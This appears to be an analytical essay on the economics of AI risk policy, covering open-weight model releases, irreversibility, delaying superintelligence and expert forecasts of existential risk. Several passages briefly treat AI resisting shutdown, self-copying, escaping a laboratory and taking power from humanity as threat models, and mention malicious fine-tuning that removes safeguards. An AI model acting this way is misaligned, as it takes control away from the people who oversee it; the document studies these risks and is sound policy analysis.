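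Many companies oppose broader limits. In July, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They argued that restrictions could weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, 2026, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, also opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*).

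China's position will strongly affect the chance of a rival release. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI, but in the same speech stressed security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness and security. American developers therefore can't treat future Chinese releases as certain, although there have been many so far.

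Some control may remain after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware may be one such chokepoint for the largest models, which people can't run on ordinary computers. Controlling hardware would do little about models small enough to run on a personal device.

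A law requiring a licence to publish weights could also face constitutional limits in the United States. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

### Learning by waiting and learning through use

Economists disagree about whether this kind of uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI slowly. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people discover AI's harms.

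In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only if:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

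Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors couldn't switch back. At the start, the extra output therefore has to exceed 0.5% of the loss.

People become more confident as time passes without a disaster. With the same figures, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors with the least potential damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output grows at 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old one.

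If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when misused, so faster growth increases the possible loss. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay affects them little. Both effects favor slower adoption. When the potential damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

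The 40-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that learning takes the same time however many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But they accept that early use might speed up learning, and they recommend studying this further.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies directly to their work by assuming that harms come to light only through use. The model has two periods. If a share x of possible users adopt AI in the first period and it is harmful, there is a probability x that the harm becomes apparent before the second. If nothing bad happens, the estimated probability of harm falls from μ to:

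μ(1 − x) ÷ [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If nobody adopts the technology, x is zero and nobody learns anything. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The laboratory has a 60% chance of detecting the harm before the second period. The last two columns show the best level of adoption in the first period.

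| How people learn about harm | Can they stop using AI? | 25% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Yes or no | Full | None |
| Through use | Yes | Full | Full |
| Through use | No | 75% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | Full | None |
| In a laboratory | No | None | None |

When the chance of harm is 35%, AI does slightly more harm than good on average in any one period. Using it can still be worthwhile if that is the only way to find out whether it is safe, because people can use it fully in the second period if it is. Irreversibility reduces the best level of use, but not to zero. If a laboratory can find the harm, irreversibility makes it better to wait, even when the chance of harm is only 25%.

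Both kinds of learning apply to open weights. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning was lab learning that directly tested what an attacker could do with the model. Other harms depend on how millions of people behave, and Gans doubts that a laboratory can predict them. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once it is widely used.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They consider a technology that a firm can expand but never scale back. The regulator knows less about the technology than the firm does, and the firm may care too little about harm to others. Under an "adaptive speed limit", the regulator caps how far the firm can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might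 learn and all the preferences they consider. The regulator also has no reason to abandon it later, which is not true of other policies with the same guarantee.

California regulators limit how fast driverless cars spread by issuing permits that let fleets grow in steps. Publishing weights is harder to divide into steps. A developer cannot release them to only 46% of the world, because anyone who has a copy can share it. For the same reason, the developer cannot follow Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to let low-risk sectors use a technology while keeping it out of dangerous ones.

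A developer can instead offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. It then learns from public use while it can still withdraw the model, and its researchers can use malicious fine-tuning to study what would happen without the safeguards. Hosted use can't show everything about open use, but it removes some of the uncertainty before the irreversible release. If the model is much less capable than existing open models, hosting it first may not be worth the delay.

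### What people lose by waiting

Critics of delay reply that lost time is irreversible too. A patient who dies while waiting for a drug does not benefit from its later approval. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues more generally that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction. A regulator that gives priority to irreversible harms therefore has to explain which harms it counts as irreversible.

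The OECD raises the same problem for climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could not recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. The calculation should include both losses, and uncertainty alone does not determine whether governments should act or wait.

Value-of-information analysis already includes the ordinary losses from delay. In a drug example from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, two years of further research would save 435.5 years of good health, but the delay would lose 127.4. The research is still worth doing because the net gain is 308.1 years. The total of 4,800 for waiting in the ten-year example also accounts for the delay.

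That total excludes benefits that a delay destroys permanently. The companies that signed the July letter fear a loss of this kind, because users who move to Chinese models during a delay might not come back. In the example without a rival, publishing at once becomes better only if the delay destroys more than 58% of the later benefits. A company could reasonably argue that it would lose that share of its own sales, but such a large loss is less plausible for society as a whole, since people who switch to another model still get much of the benefit.

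Irreversible harm from published weights also tends to last longer than the losses from delaying release. Users miss out on a model's benefits only until the developer publishes it, but attackers can use a harmful model for as long as it remains useful to them. Better models and defences may eventually make it obsolete, which limits the harm but does not return control to the developer.

### Depending on a model that the developer can withdraw

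A company can switch off a hosted model, but its users may not be able to manage without it because of their habits and institutions. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may find it impossible to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Any one developer could withdraw its model within a day, but the schools would probably switch to another. Open weights pose a different difficulty, because people can keep using their copies after the developer withdraws the model.

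The value of research done after release depends on whether the model is hosted or its weights are published. If customers depend on a hosted model, a later study is worth less because withdrawing the model costs more, as Eckermann and Willan found for medical treatments. The study still has some value unless withdrawal would do more harm than the model itself. Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw the model, so a study can't inform that decision.

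Open weights can reduce dependence on a supplier. A hospital or company with its own copy can keep using the model if the developer closes, raises its prices or receives an order like the one that suspended Fable 5. Attackers with their own copies also keep access to the model's dangerous abilities.

How irreversible a release is also depends on who causes the harm. If an open model gives bad medical advice by mistake, the developer can limit the harm by warning users and publishing a corrected version, which responsible hospitals will adopt. These measures offer little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who values a dangerous ability has no reason to update.

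A government can't recall published weights, but it can make it easier to stop depending on hosted models. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, along with changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. NICE's advice that hospitals consider its review date when they sign contracts is a modest version of this. Developers could similarly tell business customers that access to a new model is provisional, and help them keep an alternative ready until the main safety studies are complete.

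## Proposals to delay superintelligence

Some critics of the AI industry want to delay the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. If people lost control of such a system, they might be unable to switch it off, even if its developer had never published the weights. The worst outcome would be the death of everyone alive, so the choice between adopting and researching depends heavily on how analysts count a loss of that size and how likely they think it is.

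### Three calls for delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The leading developers did not pause. In October 2025 the institute issued a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

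Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

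Official measures in late 2026 were much weaker, since neither the US review framework nor European law required developers to get approval before release.

In drug appraisal terms, the 2023 letter resembles an "only in research" decision with a minimum period, and the 2025 statement resembles one with no deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty is closer to rejection. But patients in a drug trial take the drug, whereas a ban on development would leave researchers only weaker systems and theory to learn from. A rule that allowed development but delayed general use would be closer to a trial, though it would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

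### Counting the life years of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence under human control might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only the life years of people now alive.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of failure below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years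 to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

A decision-maker can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Write t for the delay in years, m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p₀ for the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r for the speed at which safety work reduces that risk. Then:

expected life years = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

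The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay that gives the highest total is:

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The last column follows from the formula and shows how low the risk must fall before launching becomes the best choice in the model.

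| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 99% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58.1 years | 93% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
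| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

A higher starting risk always lengthens the delay or leaves it unchanged. Faster safety work can lengthen or shorten it, because waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when progress is very slow, and the work is soon done when progress is very fast. The delay is longest when risk is high and progress is slow.

In the model, the delay should end when another year of waiting would lead to more deaths from ordinary causes than it would prevent by reducing the risk from superintelligence. If safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, the delay ends while superintelligence still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

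This result is sensitive to the death rate. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it places many deaths too early, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. The rule for when to stop waiting depends on the death rate at that moment, so the model overstates the loss from a short delay. With a rate of 0.76%, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached about 6%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay would be about 11 years instead of eight months. On these assumptions, the true best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

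Discounting matters as much. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the highest risk worth taking when the choice is between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. At 3.5%, the rate NICE normally applies to future health, it is about 40%. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the limit at a 3% discount rate rises to 72%, so changing these assumptions moves the limit without any new evidence about AI.

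### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system. In one scenario, developers need five years to build it, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. For the next three to four months it falls at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause between building the system and launching it is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%. In many scenarios the best policy in the model, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also involves building the system sooner so that this productive period starts earlier.

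If research on a finished system is the most useful kind, a ban on development prevents it. But Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and no one has measured them. In his model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so studying the finished system beforehand carries no risk. If a superintelligence could escape from a laboratory, studying it there would be dangerous, and the case for building it quickly would be weaker.

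Another version adds safety tests, which makes it a value-of-information model. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is and gives equal weight to seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails equals its current risk. A system with a 10% risk therefore passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them.

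Across eight scenarios, these tests raise the value of the best policy by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one scenario, good results bring the average launch forward by two years, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The policy is still better overall because the tests show when waiting is no longer worthwhile. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the weak and infrequent tests in the model.

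A pause also has drawbacks that the formulas leave out. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms improved in the meantime, AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the ban. A temporary ban might also become impossible to lift, which would make it an irreversible rejection with no option value.

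Bostrom considers a pause by a leading developer the least risky kind, because it ends when a competitor catches up. That also keeps it short, since he estimates any current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might continue after it is no longer needed. An international ban could reduce the risk that development moves elsewhere, but it would require the strongest enforcement.

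### Counting growth and money instead

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, measures the benefit of AI as economic growth. The model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

For an average American today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so 10% growth is worth a risk of death of up to about 1.7% a year. As people become richer, they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption, so the multiple rises and at some point they should stop accepting the risk for more growth.

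How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing cannot rise above a certain level, however large the income.

| Yearly risk of extinction | γ | How long to use the AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption afterwards |
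|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.57 times |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.27 times |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | Not at all | 0 | Unchanged |

Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to show how the trade-off works. With γ of 1, a society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the risk is 1%, but stops at once if it is 2%. A study that could distinguish between these two risks would be extremely valuable, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry it out.

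In Jones's model, a much higher risk is acceptable if AI also lowers death rates. Extra income is worth less the richer people are, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, and they can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take. This is why such large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by letting society pause to work on safety and the economy grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since AI is no longer the only route to a better life.

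Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US annual output per person of about $85,000. As a rough comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response.

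In the main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

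Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or when safety work is ineffective. In the main case, the best share to spend falls from 15.8% to zero if safety work is one-fifth as effective. Jones does not calculate the value of information, but this result suggests it would be high for learning how effective safety work is. Governments could learn this by funding some safety research and checking the results, which is much easier than measuring the chance of extinction.

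### What life years and dollars leave out

Economists and philosophers have objected to counting only people now alive. The same formula can show how much this choice matters. Suppose a decision-maker cares only whether humanity survives, and causes other than AI together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented number). This 0.1% replaces the ordinary death rate in the formula. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

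The delay is still finite, because waiting prolongs other dangers that a friendly superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

Giving weight to future people has a smaller effect in Jones's spending model. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Counting every future person equally would raise it much further. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley warn that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

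Readers debated the same issue in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One critic argued that Bostrom's moral assumption determines his conclusion in advance, and cited nuclear waste policy as evidence that governments care about people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population, and that it is useful to work out what one moral view implies without endorsing it as the whole truth. The paper says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

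A total of life years also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could represent the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would still score slightly better than not launching, with an average of 42 years per person instead of 40. NICE also adds up health across patients, but it does not approve treatments that kill most of them to lengthen the lives of a few.

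The best timing also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Jones's model supports the same conclusion, because extra income is worth more to poor people.

Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse risky surgery. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent and argues that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a possible thousand-year life. If he is right, Bostrom's model assigns people preferences they do not have. NICE takes its quality weights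 from public surveys, and researchers could survey the public about this choice too, though answers to such an unfamiliar question might not be stable.

Loss of control is even harder to express in life years. By that measure, a superintelligence that took power from humanity but kept people healthy would count as a success. Bostrom accepts this implication. The 97% limit applies to extinction, and he writes that the highest tolerable chance of a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be "plausibly as high as 100%", since such a system might not kill everyone. An analyst could give life under its rule a lower quality weight, but the EQ-5D questionnaire would not help in choosing one, because it has questions on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and none on freedom or self-government.

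The second condition in the October 2025 statement, strong public support, is another way to address this gap, since it makes consent a separate requirement instead of converting it into life years. An appraisal body could do the same, but it would then have no single total to maximise, and value-of-information analysis requires one.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Even with an agreed unit, a small change in the probability of catastrophe can reverse the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a technology brings a benefit of 5,000 if it causes no catastrophe and a loss of 1,000,000 if it does, while rejecting it brings zero.

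| Chance of catastrophe | Average result of adopting | Better choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,900 | Adopt | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,995 | Adopt | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | −25 | Reject | 4,975 |
| 1% | −5,050 | Reject | 4,950 |
| 10% | −95,500 | Reject | 4,500 |

The decision changes from approval to rejection when the probability of catastrophe reaches just under 0.5%. At 0.1%, perfect information is worth 1,000 because it would prevent a loss of 1,000,000 in one case out of a thousand. At 1%, the decision-maker already rejects the technology, so perfect information is worth 4,950, because it would recover the benefit of 5,000 in the 99% of cases where the technology is harmless. If rejection is available and safe, information is never worth more than 5,000, however large the catastrophe.

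As with the uplift trials, the value of a real test depends on the starting probability of catastrophe. For example, a test might never give a false alarm but miss some dangerous systems. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, such a test is worth 500 even if it catches only half of the dangerous systems. At 1%, the same test is worth nothing, because a system that passes is still too risky to adopt. At that probability, a test has to catch more than 50.5% of dangerous systems to be of any use, and one that catches 80% is worth 2,950. At 10%, it has to catch more than 95.5%.

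The people most worried about superintelligence therefore need the strongest evidence to change their minds about launching it. For someone who starts at 10%, no result from a modest programme of safety tests would justify a launch, although researchers could still use the results to make the system safer.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

The example sets the catastrophic loss at 1,000,000. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that sometimes nobody can justify a limit on the loss, and that cost-benefit analysis may then fail altogether.

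The average loss can be infinite even when the chance of any loss is small. Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a 1% chance, a loss of 2,000 has a 0.5% chance, a loss of 4,000 has a 0.25% chance, and so on without end. The chance of any loss at all is only 2%. But each step doubles the loss and halves its probability, so each adds 10 to the average, which is therefore infinite. If the probability fell to a third at each step instead of a half, the average would be just 30. Statisticians say that a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme results falls too slowly, as it does in the first series.

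Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains why fat tails may be common. When people know how widely results vary, extreme results can be so rare that they hardly affect the average. But people usually have to estimate the variation from limited experience, and they may underestimate it. Allowing for this makes extreme results more likely, and the tail stays fat after any finite amount of further evidence.

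Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about wellbeing, that losing a given amount of income hurts more and more, without limit, as people get closer to having nothing. The expected harm is then infinite. This result, the "dismal theorem", implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

Under the theorem, a regulator with a safe alternative would reject the technology whatever its benefits. Research would be useless for the decision, since no study could thin the tail enough to change it. But delaying superintelligence is not a safe alternative, because pandemics and wars would remain possible and may have fat tails too. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't rank them.

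Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) raised the related objection that it makes little sense to assume the harm from losing one more unit of income can grow without limit. If that harm has a limit, the expected loss is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution sometimes justifies more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

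Weitzman (2011) answered that the basic ideas mattered more than the technicalities. This is a reasonable defence, because a limit on losses makes the average loss finite but not reliable. In the series above, the average is 110 if losses stop at about 1 million and 210 if they stop at about 1 billion, so an analyst who doesn't know where they stop can't tell which figure is right.

If analysts count only the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive, and assume each has 40 years left, extinction would take at most 328 billion life years from them. The dismal theorem requires potentially unlimited losses, so it does not apply to Bostrom's model. Counting future generations makes the limit far larger and much harder to estimate, so the choice of whom to count also determines how much the most extreme losses dominate the decision.

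### Where the probabilities come from

No one has observed a superintelligence, so every estimate of its danger is a judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In the invented example, either figure would be at least ten times the risk at which adoption stops being worthwhile.

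Other well-informed people give much lower figures. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to work out why they disagreed, a method called "adversarial collaboration". The concerned group consisted of AI experts, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events.

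*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports that a group concerned about AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. Discussion did little to narrow the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive, which someone deciding on a delay needs to know.

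The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by about one point, or 5%.

In a separate study published the same year, the institute sought better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their view of the risk. It turned their responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would affect their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. The questions due to be resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Careful interviews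 can evidently improve the questions, although only eight people made the estimates and none of the answers was yet known.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses "value of information" to mean how far an answer would be expected to move a person's forecast. It gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and would still put it at 3% after a deadly cyberattack. A question about cyberattacks has no value for that person. In drug appraisal, an answer has value only if it would also change a decision.

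The two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose someone puts the risk at 3% and asks a question with a 15% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise the estimate to 10%, and a "no" would lower it to about 1.8%. On average the answer moves the estimate by 2.1 percentage points, but it is worth nothing because, with the invented payoffs above, this person would reject the technology either way. Now suppose someone starts at 0.6% and asks a question that is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.4% or 0.8%. The answer moves the estimate by only 0.2 points, but it is worth 490 because the lower estimate would justify adoption.

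With the same payoffs, the institute's two groups would make opposite decisions. The sceptics, whose estimate is 0.12%, would adopt the technology, and the concerned group, whose estimate is 20%, would reject it. The decision changes at 0.5%, so the sceptics' estimate would have to rise by about 0.4 percentage points to reverse their decision, while the concerned group's would have to fall by more than 19. New evidence is therefore much more likely to persuade the sceptics to wait than to persuade the concerned group to go ahead. An average shift of one point is a poor guide to this, because a group's decision changes only if a particular answer moves its estimate past 0.5%.

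These forecasts are also old. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal article on the collaboration, reports forecasts that participants made in April and May 2023, before almost all the models and incidents that a regulator would consider today. Asking the same people again would show whether, and in which direction, three years of evidence had changed their forecasts.

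The difficulty of persuading either group is a problem for the October 2025 statement, which would lift its ban once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe. If experts interpret the same evidence as differently as these participants did, they might not agree for decades, even if the technology were safe. Supporters and opponents of a ban could reduce the risk of such a delay by naming in advance the test results that would change their minds.
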